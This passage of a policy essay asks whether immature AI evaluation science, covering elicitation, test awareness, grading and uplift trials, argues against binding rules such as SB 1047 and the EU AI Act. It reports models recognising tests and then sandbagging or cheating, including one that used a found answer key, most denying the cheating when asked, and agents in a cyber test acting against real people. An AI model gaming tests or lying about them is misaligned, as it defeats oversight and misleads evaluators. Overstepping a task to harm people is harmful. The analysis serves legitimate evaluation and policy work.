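The usual formula treats a test score as true ability plus random error. This works tolerably for people because random errors cancel out over many questions. Systematic errors, such as those caused by the evaluator's instructions, don't have to cancel. With 1,000 questions, random error in an average score is at most about 3 percentage points either way, but if the instructions lower the model's score by 10 points on every question, adding more questions won't reveal that loss.

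Poor elicitation of dangerous capabilities usually makes a model look safer than it is. An evaluator may have a few weeks with a model, while attackers have no deadline and only one of them has to find a better method. Evaluators therefore try to test under conditions that favor the attacker, often with safeguards switched off.

Making evaluations more realistic can be dangerous. The UK's AI Security Institute reports in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it gave agents internet access during a cyber evaluation because a real attacker would have it. In a small number of runs, the agents went outside the task and took sustained action against real people. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, then tightened internet access and added live monitoring before resuming most of its work in the fall. These precautions seem necessary, but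 an agent with restricted internet access is a less realistic attacker, so safer tests may elicit less of its capability.

### Models that recognize a test

Even good elicitation assumes that the model behaves in a test as it would elsewhere. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) drew on more than 100 experts, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organizations. It found that reliable testing before release had become harder, because models more often distinguished tests from real use and exploited loopholes in evaluations. Dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected until after release.

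A model that recognizes a test can distort the result in either direction. It may deliberately underperform, or "sandbag", or it may cheat (*EvalDetectBench*, 2026). *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 guessed that it was taking BrowseComp, a test of web research, then found the answer key and used it. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that the AI Security Institute found cheating by all five leading models it checked in cyber tests, and that most did not admit it when questioned.

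The effect of test awareness on safety results is harder to determine. *SayDo* (2026) put models in charge of simulated robots and gave them hazardous instructions. Where the reasoning was visible, the models seemed to suspect a test in 19% of single-turn episodes and 6% of those in which they controlled the robot step by step. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash behaved unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it suspected a test and 39% of the others. It may behave better when it suspects a test, or it may suspect a test more often when the instruction is blatantly dangerous, which is also when a model is most likely to refuse. The paper found no systematic effect of awareness on outcomes. In one episode, a model reasoned that refusing might be the correct answer in a simulated test, but poured the liquid because it decided that was probably what the test required.

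Another limitation is that researchers can count only the suspicions a model writes down. Anthropic reported written signs of awareness in about 9% of transcripts in one evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7. *SayDo* found none in the reasoning summaries of Claude Fable 5.2, a later model, but a summary can omit such signs.

This problem affects some tests more than others. A test of whether a model would misbehave if given the chance is much less reliable if the model knows it is being tested. Testing whether it can break into a network is less affected, at least when the model succeeds, because an evaluator can read the log and check that the break-in was genuine. When the model fails, the log may not show whether it was unable or unwilling.

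### Scoring the results

Scoring is simple when the task is to retrieve a file from a protected server, because the model either gets the file or doesn't. It is harder when the task is to write a useful laboratory protocol, because a person or, increasingly, another language model has to grade the answer, and graders disagree.

Raw agreement between graders can be misleading because some of it happens by chance. Two graders who each mark 90% of answers harmless at random will agree about 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If two real graders who also each mark 90% harmless agree on 85% of answers, they have achieved only a sixth of the possible improvement over chance: (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.17. This figure is Cohen's kappa, one of several statistics that correct for chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

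Caban surveyed 55 papers on evaluating agents and found that 26 reported no chance-corrected agreement statistic. The survey deliberately included known kinds of failure, so the proportion may not hold for the whole field. Caban proposes a minimum of 0.80, on a related statistic, for any score that decides whether a developer has complied with a rule. This is achievable, since kappa was between 0.85 and 0.92 when *SayDo* rechecked its counts of suspicious episodes with a different prompt and a second grading model. However, graders with the same blind spot can agree perfectly and be wrong, so high agreement is necessary but doesn't show that a test is valid.

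Small faults at each stage of an evaluation can add up to a large one. Caban gives the example of an evaluation that loses 30% of its validity in the choice of tasks, 20% in the simulated environment and 25% in the grading, which leaves only 42% (0.7 × 0.8 × 0.75). The percentages are invented, and Caban presents the multiplication as a rough guide rather than a theorem. But readers have no way to estimate the real losses behind many published scores. NIST, the US government's standards agency, notes that some benchmark results lack error bars and that many evaluations lack a relevant human baseline.

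### A laboratory trial

The last stage is to infer real-world danger from a score. For the novice with the virus, the best available check is a trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). It was the largest and longest randomized trial of how much language models help novices with complex biology in a physical laboratory. One of the paper's two senior authors works at METR.

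The trial had 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, with minimal laboratory experience. They could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous requests turned off. The other 76 had only the internet, and the researchers blocked AI tools on their devices. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before learning which group they were in.

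Five tasks together modeled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants had to measure small volumes of liquid accurately, grow human cells, assemble DNA, produce a virus that carried a gene for a fluorescent protein, and measure RNA. They received goals but no protocols, and had to pick their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The main outcome, which the researchers had registered in advance, was success at all three middle tasks. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

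| Outcome | With models | Internet only | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.759 |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
| Grew cells successfully, among those who stayed for the full study | 79.7% | 62.5% | 0.025 |

The models made no significant difference to the main outcome, but other results were more favorable. The group with models successfully grew cells about six days sooner and had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. In a post hoc analysis that pooled all the tasks, the researchers estimated that the models made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74, which would mean that the models made success less likely, to 2.62.

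Tests on a computer suggest a much larger effect. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that novices with language models answered biology questions and coding problems with over 17% accuracy, against about 5% for novices with only the internet. The paper's headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio, and accuracy itself was about 3.5 times as high. The two studies had different participants and tasks, so the figures of 3.5 and 1.4 aren't cleanly comparable. But the gap is in the direction one would expect if knowing the answer is only part of laboratory work.

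The trial's records suggest some reasons. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, errors that a novice would have trouble noticing. Forty percent of the participants with models never uploaded a picture of their work. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

The success rates of 5.2% and 6.6% don't rule out that models help. The researchers had planned for rates of about 40% with models and 19% without, and so few people finished that the trial lost most of its statistical power. With so few successes, it would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. The trial also left out some of the hardest parts of a real attempt, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and Hong and colleagues caution against using it as an estimate of the worst case.

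The trial's age is another limitation. Two new models came out while it was running, and the results appeared six months after it ended. For *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who run such trials about the methodological problems they face. The emerging solutions they document include shared libraries of tasks, which would let researchers start the next trial without designing everything again. For now, the most realistic kind of test is also the slowest, and the best laboratory evidence about novices concerns models that developers have since replaced several times.

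### What a run of failures proves

Suppose the regulator settles for something simpler than a human trial and sets a legal limit of less than 1% on a model's success rate at a certain dangerous task. If the evaluator runs the task 50 times and the model fails every time, that is not enough to show that the model meets the limit.

If the true success rate is p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. The highest success rate that remains plausible, at the usual 95% confidence level, is the one for which that chance has fallen to 5%:

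(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For small p, the solution is close to p = 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Attempts, all failures | 3/n | Exact upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 25.9% |
| 50 | 6% | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3% | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1% | 0.99% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.10% |

If a model fails all 50 attempts at a task, its true success rate could still be almost 6%. To show that the rate is below 1%, the evaluator needs about 300 failures in a row, or about 475 attempts if the model succeeds once. A 1% limit may also be less strict than it looks, since an attacker who can try 100 times with a 1% chance each time has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

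Running 300 attempts is feasible for automated tests but much harder for human trials, in which every attempt needs a person and weeks of laboratory time. But more attempts solve only the statistical part of the problem. The 300 failures put an upper bound on the success rate only for one model, with one set of prompts and tools, on the tasks the evaluator chose. The rate could be higher if somebody writes a better prompt, connects the model to specialized software or fine-tunes it on relevant data. If the model was sandbagging, 3,000 failures would be as uninformative as 50. To extend the bound to all attackers, the evaluator would have to draw attempts at random from everything attackers might try, and nobody has such a list.

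One genuine success proves that a model can do a task, even if elicitation was poor, but a failure doesn't prove that it can't. Even good evaluators will therefore find it much easier to show that a model has a capability than that it lacks one.

### What has become dependable

The best demonstrations that a dangerous capability is present come from cybersecurity, where outcomes are easy to check. In December 2026, the AI Security Institute described results on Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network for practicing attacks (a "cyber range"), in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. The range has stronger defenses than the institute's earlier one, and its designers did not plant a way in. Both models in the title broke in without human help on every completed run, while an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

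Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, the quickest of which took 5 hours 18 minutes and an estimated $50 of computing. By the same arithmetic that limits the value of failures, 12 successes in 12 attempts put the success rate on this range above about 78%. Thesis9 cautions against generalizing too far because the models' safeguards were off, the simulated company had no security team watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start. These conditions affect how worried a real company should be, but it remains implausible that the model lacks serious hacking ability.

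Comparisons between models are fairly dependable too, because most of a test's flaws affect both models. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compared the same two generations on attacks against real software and hardware, among other tests.

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol at every difficulty level except the last, where both scored zero. The AI Security Institute ranked the two models in the same order on a quite different test, so there is little reason to doubt the ranking. The difficulty labels are less reliable, since GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones, and GPT-6 Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. A rule that took effect when a model could solve "Hard" challenges would rely on the weakest part of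 these results. The zeros in the last row are limited as evidence in the same way as any other failure.

Evaluators have also begun to agree on method. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced the first guidance document from a network of ten members, including the US, the EU and Japan. No such shared document existed when Newsom vetoed SB 1047.

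### Absence and probability

Evaluators themselves present their field as unfinished. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, released as a draft for comment in January 2026, described consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations as "only beginning to emerge". The agency's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, wrote the draft. Guidance on measuring uplift is even less advanced. The first public draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), appeared on November 24 and is open for comment until February. In Britain, the AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) acknowledged in October that capabilities had advanced faster than several of the practices used to manage risk. It added that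 the institute was not seeking to mandate requirements for developers.

Showing that a model lacks a dangerous capability remains the hardest task, as companies' statements about their most capable models reflect. In August 2026 OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out that its upcoming Astra model had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Bengio and colleagues found the same pattern in biology, where several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make weapons. "Cannot rule out" may mean that a model came close to the threshold, or only that the test was too weak to settle the question. Better tests would reduce the doubt caused by weak testing but couldn't remove it, for the reasons the 300 failures show.

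The probability of actual harm is even harder to estimate, because it depends on facts that no test of a model measures. The laboratory trial estimated that a model made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely. Assume, generously, that the same is true of a whole attack, and that one attempt in a thousand would work without the model. If ten people try in a year, the model raises the chance of at least one success from 1.0% to 1.4%. If a thousand people try, it raises the chance from 63% to 75%. Intelligence agencies and criminologists would have to estimate how many people would try and how many of them the police would stop first, and their estimates could easily be wrong by more than the difference between a good capability test and a bad one.

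## What different binding rules need from measurement

Even if the critics are right about compute and capability tests, only some laws depend on them. Police need a way to measure speed to enforce a speed limit, but not to enforce a duty to report crashes. The last step of the immaturity argument, from weak measurement to no binding rules, holds only if every rule depends on measurement as a speed limit does.

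### Nine kinds of rule

The last column of the table rates how much force the objection has against each kind of rule.

| Rule | What someone must measure or define | What a mistake does | Force of the objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical capability limit | The model's best performance on a valid stand-in for the harm | Bans a harmless model or clears a dangerous one | Strong |
| Compute filter | Operations used in training | Adds paperwork or misses a capable model | Moderate |
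| Mandatory testing without a pass mark | The model's performance, with no agreed line | Wastes money or gives false reassurance | Moderate |
| Outside audit | Whether the developer kept its promises | Certifies a careless developer | Moderate |
| Liability | Harm that has already happened, its cause, and the care taken | Makes the wrong party pay | Weak to moderate |
| Published safety framework | Nothing beyond what the developer chooses | Lets an empty document pass | Weak |
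| Incident reporting | Whether an event counts as an incident | Produces too many reports or too few | Very weak |
| Whistleblower protection | Whether an employer punished a protected report | Leaves an employee exposed | Very weak |
| Flat prohibition of an act | Whether someone did it | Punishes or excuses the wrong person | Very weak if others can observe the act |

A law might forbid the release of any model that succeeds at a dangerous biology task more than 1% of the time. To enforce it, a regulator would need a valid task, strong elicitation, a model that isn't sandbagging and about 300 straight failed attempts. That law would be a mistake today. Cybersecurity is closer to being ready for such a law, because a model that breaks into a test network has demonstrated that ability, and regulators could at least act on successes.

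A rule without a pass mark needs much less from measurement. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, the EU's AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them and document adversarial testing, but it sets no score that a model must stay below. A bad test can still give false reassurance under this rule, but it doesn't by itself keep a model off the market.

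Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that if crossing a compute threshold only means registering a model with the government, the cost to a company covered by accident is practically negligible compared with the risks. The models that the threshold misses are the more serious problem.

Incident reporting depends very little on evaluation science. A company doesn't need to know how dangerous its model is to report that someone stole it. It does need to know what counts as an incident, and that can take years to settle. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique for the Institute for Security and Technology, cites a 2022 US law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, which still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years after Congress passed it. Better benchmarks wouldn't fix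 that drafting failure. Reporting also has a gap for models that anyone can download, because the developer can't see what happens to them.

Whistleblower protection is easier still, since Congress can copy laws that already protect people who report financial misconduct. But Khan warns that a phrase such as "severe risk" needs a definition before a court can use it.

Audits vary more in how much measurement they need. An auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it promised by reading records and interviewing staff. Judging whether the remaining risk is acceptable requires the same immature science as a capability limit. Khan notes that there is also hardly anyone to hire as an auditor. But the US has only about five frontier developers, so government employees could do the work.

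Under liability rules, a court can measure harm that has already happened instead of relying on a test to predict it. The court must still decide what caused the harm and whether the developer took enough care. Casper and colleagues would let courts compare a defendant's safety documents with those of its competitors, which doesn't require an absolute measure of safety. The drawback is that a judgment comes too late to undo a catastrophe.

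A recent change to EU law shows that prohibitions can depend less on measurement than other rules do. European standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025 for the technical standards on high-risk AI systems, such as AI safety components in regulated products. Partly for that reason, an amending law adopted in May 2026 postponed the rules for those systems, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, since updated). The same law added new prohibitions, which didn't need the standards and took effect on 2 December 2026.

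Rules that need little measurement may also achieve little. CSIS sees an emerging consensus on requiring developers to implement and publish safety frameworks, but ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) criticizes California's version of this requirement for not making a company reduce the risks it finds. Most of the rules near the bottom of the table collect information or punish wrongdoing after the fact. Stopping a dangerous release usually requires some judgment about the model. Security rules are an exception, because a company can secure its model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, without knowing exactly what a thief could do with them.

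### When waiting pays

Even an imperfect rule may be worth having now. Suppose, with invented figures, that a type of model has a 1% chance each year of causing a $1 billion loss, which is an expected loss of $10 million a year. A rule that halves the chance has an expected benefit of $5 million a year, so it is worth having only if compliance costs less than that.

Suppose instead that half of the experts put the chance at 0.1% and half at 1.9%, and that a legislator finds both camps equally credible. The average is still 1%, so the expected benefit is still $5 million, and uncertainty by itself gives no reason to wait.

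Legislators have to vote on the rule even if they reject the calculation because they think no probability is defensible. Casper and colleagues quote Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who have written that estimating the probability of risk from artificial general intelligence isn't meaningful. At a cost of $3 million, the rule pays for itself if the chance of disaster is above 0.6%, so a legislator who votes against it on cost grounds is betting that the chance is lower, even if they decline to estimate it.

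Waiting can make sense if it will bring information that might change the decision. Suppose a study will show in one year which experts are right, and the legislator is planning for ten years. If the chance is 1.9%, the rule saves $9.5 million a year and costs $3 million, for a net gain of $6.5 million. If the chance is 0.1%, the rule saves $0.5 million a year, for a net loss of $2.5 million. Ignoring interest, the options compare as follows.

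| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt the rule permanently now | 10 × $2 million | $20 million |
| Wait for the study, then adopt only if the risk is high | ½ × 9 × $6.5 million | $29.25 million |
| Adopt now, then repeal after a year if the risk is low | $2 million + $29.25 million | $31.25 million |

Waiting is better than adopting a permanent rule because it avoids a 50% chance of being stuck for nine years with a rule that isn't worth its cost. A repealable rule is better than both, since it also reduces the risk during the year of the study, but only if the legislature can actually repeal it. If compliance also required a one-off investment that companies couldn't recover after repeal, adopting the repealable rule now would remain the best choice only if that investment was below $4 million. This is because waiting gives up $2 million in the first year in exchange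 for a 50% chance of never having to make the investment.

The case for waiting is weaker if the study needs data that companies will provide only when the law requires it. A legislator who waits a year then knows no more than before and has lost $2 million. The case is also weaker if waiting risks irreversible harm, such as the release of a pathogen or the theft of a model, because a legislature can later repeal a reporting duty.

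This calculation assumes that the rule halves the risk, and weak measurement can make that assumption wrong. Suppose the rule relies on a test that catches only one dangerous model in five. The rule then cuts the risk by 10% instead of 50%, and its benefit falls to $1 million a year, well below its cost. A duty to report incidents doesn't lose its value in this way. Bad tests are therefore a good reason to reject the rules that rely on them, and the legislator can judge the other rules separately.

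### The evidence dilemma

The choice between a premature rule and a harmful delay is the evidence dilemma described earlier. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* takes this idea from the first international scientific report on AI safety, which warned that waiting could make it impossible to reduce the risk if capabilities jump suddenly.

The California Report shares the doubts about evaluation but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion to the immaturity argument. It says that if evidence is scarce, the law should help produce it. Besides incident reporting, it recommends public disclosure and legal protection for outside researchers who test models. Under the general approach, which the report calls "trust but verify," the state relies on developers' expertise because they know the technology best, but arranges for others to check their claims. The report also recommends that thresholds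 be adjustable and that lawmakers be able to replace the metric as well as the number.

The report also argues for using a broad range of evidence, including simulations and comparisons with other industries. It gives the example that nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would cause enormous harm. Physicists could make that prediction from a well-tested theory. Evaluators have no comparable theory for AI, so a forecast of harm from a model deserves less confidence than the example suggests.

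The November 2026 sequel from the Carnegie Endowment, by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, treats SB 53 as an experiment in this approach, but most of the unfinished work it lists concerns verification. California needs more capacity to evaluate models, enough information about serious incidents must reach the government, and the state should prepare for recursive self-improvement, in which AI fully automates AI research. Until outsiders can check the disclosures, the law mainly provides the companies' own accounts of themselves. One of the writers has since moved to Anthropic and one of the advisers to OpenAI, although this doesn't make the recommendations wrong.

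### How much evidence, and for which rules

Researchers who want policy to follow evidence disagree about what that implies. Five days before Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024) argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* that "highly committal policy" should meet a high evidentiary standard. They warned that legislation passed without a clear understanding of the risks might do more harm than good, and that the compute numbers in the EU and US rules had no solid evidence behind them. They proposed more research, early-warning tests, reports of harm after release, and a blueprint that would match possible developments to policy responses. Such a blueprint could be useful because people who disagree about whether AI will soon enable large cyberattacks might still agree on what to do if it does.

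Casper and colleagues replied in February 2025 by dividing regulation into two types. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, and process regulation limits how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts on the package is a process rule. They accept that limited understanding can be a legitimate, though not always decisive, reason to postpone substantive rules. But they think it is a reason to adopt process rules, because these rules produce the missing knowledge.

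They list 15 such measures. Nine only require developers to document something, such as their risk assessments, security or procedures for shutting a model down. By their count, in early 2025 the EU had fully adopted nine of the 15 and the United States had adopted one, a government AI institute.

Their strongest argument is that evidence gathered while governments wait is skewed by what companies choose to disclose and what researchers can measure. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, for example, the company never published a report on what had gone wrong. Harms that are hard to measure leave little evidence even if they are serious, so a high standard of proof makes rules against them harder to justify.

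The two groups are closer than this exchange suggests. Bommasani and colleagues also want more transparency and a registry of capable models, but they don't spell out what regulators should require or define "highly committal". If the term means substantive regulation, Casper and colleagues mostly agree with them. If it covers any law with a penalty, the standard would block the measures most likely to produce the evidence it requires. Casper and colleagues fairly complain that nobody could tell when the proposed research milestones had been met, which would let an opponent of regulation keep asking for more.

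Substance and process also overlap more than they seem to. One of the 15 measures is an independent assessment of a model's risks, which counts as process but relies on evaluators whose methods are still unsettled. Casper and colleagues reply to the concern about cost that the leading developers have already promised to do much of this, but that doesn't help a newcomer that has made no such promise. They also say that if reporting duties lead to stricter laws later, as some fear, it will be because the information persuaded policymakers. That answer is good when the information is sound, but a misleading test result could also persuade policymakers.

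Casper and colleagues also compare calls for more evidence with the tobacco industry's tactics, and note that five of the earlier paper's 17 authors hadn't disclosed ties to companies. Neither point shows that the high standard is wrong. Within a year, five of the 17, including Bommasani, had helped produce the California Report, which recommends evidence-generating rules much like those Casper and colleagues want.

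### Binding before the science settles

Lawmakers can make a rule more like the repealable one in the example by scheduling reviews, although a review changes little if the reviewer can only recommend amendments, as in California. They can also give the law an expiry date, so that it lapses unless the legislature renews it. This protects companies from a bad rule that nobody gets around to repealing, but it also lets opponents end a good rule by blocking one renewal vote.

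Legislators can also let a regulator update the number, as the EU has done. Article 51 of the AI Act requires the European Commission to amend the 10^25 threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The Commission can also supplement the law's benchmarks and indicators, which could give capability tests a larger role.

The Commission has been slow to use this power. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies, and experts including Yoshua Bengio supported a revision (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*). By the following April the Commission still hadn't committed to a change, although people expected tens of models to cross the threshold within months (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). A fast procedure doesn't help much if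 officials can't agree whether to raise or lower the threshold. Article 51 lists better algorithms as a reason for an update, and better algorithms tend to favor a lower threshold, while the governments were asking for a higher one.

The European Commission defines systemic risk by reference to the most advanced models "at any given point in time", so the EU's concept of systemic risk can change without an amendment to the law. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that a developer must rebut the presumption of systemic risk with evidence about its model's capabilities. If the tests are too weak to provide that evidence, the model stays covered. Under a law that required the regulator to prove danger, the same weak tests would favor the developer.

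Article 55 sets a flexible requirement instead of a number. Developers must evaluate their models with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", so the duty should become more demanding as evaluation improves. But official standards for general-purpose models don't exist, and as of October 2026 the Commission hadn't asked anyone to write them, according to European Parliament Research. The Commission directs companies to a voluntary Code of Practice instead. *Article 55* requires a developer that follows neither the code nor a standard to show another adequate way of complying.

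The duty still carries penalties. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

### Who decides what a vague duty means

Critics can reply that a vague duty changes only who has to solve the measurement problem. El Filali and Bedar argue in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) that the AI Act makes evaluation a legal obligation "without stabilizing its technical meaning". Developers have to work out that meaning while experts still disagree about it. Achiam's proposed trigger, based on what a developer should expect its model to do, has the same weakness.

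The problem extends beyond technical tests. One commitment in the Code of Practice concerns who inside a company is responsible for managing systemic risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets that commitment using the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding law and the purpose of the text, then offers a checklist. This is normal legal work, and it makes the duty clearer, but the paper was published more than a year after the AI Act's duties began to apply, so a company that had to comply in 2025 didn't have the checklist.

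Regulators could fill the gaps themselves if they had enough people. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff just before its enforcement powers began (Stan 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A unit of that size will depend heavily on what developers tell it about their own models. Khan expects something similar in the United States, where an agency that keeps updating its standards is always open to influence from the most technically capable party involved. She thinks whoever writes the benchmarks will determine what the law means in practice, even if the statute looks neutral.

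A binding rule can use a vague standard. Courts have applied the duty of "reasonable care" to doctors and drivers for generations without reducing it to a number. But courts can compare a doctor with thousands of other doctors, while a handful of AI companies largely set the practice by which a court would judge them. Lawmakers can limit this influence by requiring regulators to publish draft standards, take public comments and give reasons for each change, as US administrative law already requires for binding rules. These steps take time, so a flexible standard would lose some of the speed that made it attractive.

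### A federal test that cannot block release

The proposal Khan criticizes is OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework, published on June 2, 2026. Developers would have to submit the most capable models to NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), as it was then called, for evaluation before release. CAISI could recommend safeguards but couldn't stop a release. The developer would publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed its deadline, even for lack of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty.

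Khan concludes that "mandatory" comes close to meaning "advisory" here. She accepts that disclosure and liability may be enough for most risks, but not for an irreversible catastrophe. Eight days later, Anthropic proposed a system modeled on aviation regulation, in which the government could block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed its tests.

The immaturity argument gives OpenAI's design some support. A regulator that blocks a product must be able to defend its test results against a well-funded company, and it would struggle to defend results from biology tests. Publishing a doubtful result does less damage than blocking a product because of one. This reasoning is weaker when a model has broken into a well-defended test network on every attempt. A law could let the regulator block releases based on demonstrated successes like that and require only disclosure when results are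 ambiguous.

Immature measurement does not justify the deadline rule, however. If tests are hard to run and interpret, evaluators need more time, but the blueprint would release the model when their time runs out. Khan suggests a limited extension instead. A draft House bill implies a budget of about $100 million a year for CAISI, and she expects a shortage of expert staff more than of computing power.

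The blueprint would also have Congress override state laws on the same risks. Those laws rely largely on published frameworks and incident reports, which already work without mature tests. The federal replacement would add evaluations for loss of control and recursive self-improvement, for which no accepted measures exist. Khan warns that if Congress overrode the state laws before the federal system was ready, the country could go years with neither system working.

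### International red lines

A red line is a limit that governments agree no one may cross, and they can write it as a prohibited act or a measured threshold. "No state may let an AI system launch nuclear weapons without a human decision" prohibits an act. Other governments would find it very hard to check compliance, but they would need inspections and intelligence to do so, and better AI benchmarks wouldn't help. "No one may deploy a model that can copy itself to new computers in more than 5% of attempts" sets a threshold, so every dispute about tasks, elicitation and sandbagging applies to it. Governments that distrust each other would also have to agree on the test and give one another access to their models.

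A rule can be worded as a ban on an act and still depend on measuring capability. If a treaty bans "releasing a model that can help a novice build a biological weapon", nobody can tell whether a release breaks it without a capability evaluation. One verified success could prove a violation, but a falsely accused government would struggle to clear itself. Bommasani and colleagues suggest using tests to warn governments before a model reaches a red line. A false alarm would then lead to a closer look at the model, which is more tolerable than falsely accusing a country of breaking a treaty.

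## The SB 1047 veto and its case for risk over size

California came close to adopting binding rules for frontier models in 2024. State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February, and the Senate passed it in May by 32 votes to 1. In August Wiener amended the bill on advice from industry, removing a planned state division for frontier models and a penalty for perjury, according to a legislative summary by Bustamante. The Assembly then passed it by 48 to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9. Newsom (2024) vetoed it on September 29, criticizing the bill for selecting models by their size instead of their actual risks.

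### What the bill required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. The bill's separate threshold for fine-tuned models also required a cost of more than $10 million.

In 2024 the bill's two main conditions, on compute and cost, nearly coincided. At the $1.80 an hour that Heim assumed for an H100 chip, 10^26 operations cost about $125 million. The bill required a state agency to reset the compute figures every year, starting by January 2027, but only the Legislature could change the $100 million cost threshold, as the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee pointed out. At Heim's price, $100 million buys 8 × 10^25 operations, so lowering the compute threshold below that would not have covered any more models.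 If the price of computing halved, a model would need more than 1.6 × 10^26 operations to meet the cost condition.

Most of the duties concerned "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage caused by a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or by a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Other harms of similar gravity also counted. The duties varied widely in how much they relied on contested measurements.

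| Duty | What someone would have had to establish | Reliance on contested measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Secure the model and be able to shut it down | Whether the controls existed and worked | Low |
| Write, publish and follow a safety protocol | Whether the developer kept to its own document | Low |
| Let employees report concerns without punishment | What the employer did, and whether the employee had reasonable cause for concern | Low |
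| Report safety incidents within 72 hours | Whether an event, such as the theft of a model, increased the risk of critical harm | Low to moderate |
| Hire an outside auditor every year from 2026 | Whether the developer met its other duties | Moderate |
| Test the model before release and keep records | Whether the model could cause critical harm | High |
| Withhold a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm | How likely the harm was, and how much risk was acceptable | Very high |

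The immaturity argument applies mainly to the last two duties in the table. A developer would have had to judge the chance of a catastrophe from tests that cannot show that a model lacks a dangerous ability. Record-keeping would have been easier, since the developer only had to record enough detail for others to repeat its tests. The quality of the benchmarks would have made little difference to the first three duties.

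The bill also let the state attorney general sue. In deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court could compare the developer's protocol with those of companies with similarly powerful models, as Casper and colleagues later proposed. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the training compute, and 30% for later violations. The developer could also owe damages.

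### Size, risk and small models

Newsom described the key question as whether to regulate by the cost and amount of computation or by "the system's actual risks". SB 1047 used both: cost and compute determined which developers had to test their models, and risk determined which models they could release. Testing a model for risk is less reliable than measuring its compute, so someone who thinks evaluation is too immature for law has more reason to object to a risk threshold than to a compute threshold. Newsom asked for rules based on risk, but also for better science first.

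Newsom's claim that smaller, specialized models might be as dangerous as large ones has held up well. The drug-design tool that produced candidate nerve agents was small, and SB 1047 would not have covered most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, if the company's statement about its training compute is right.

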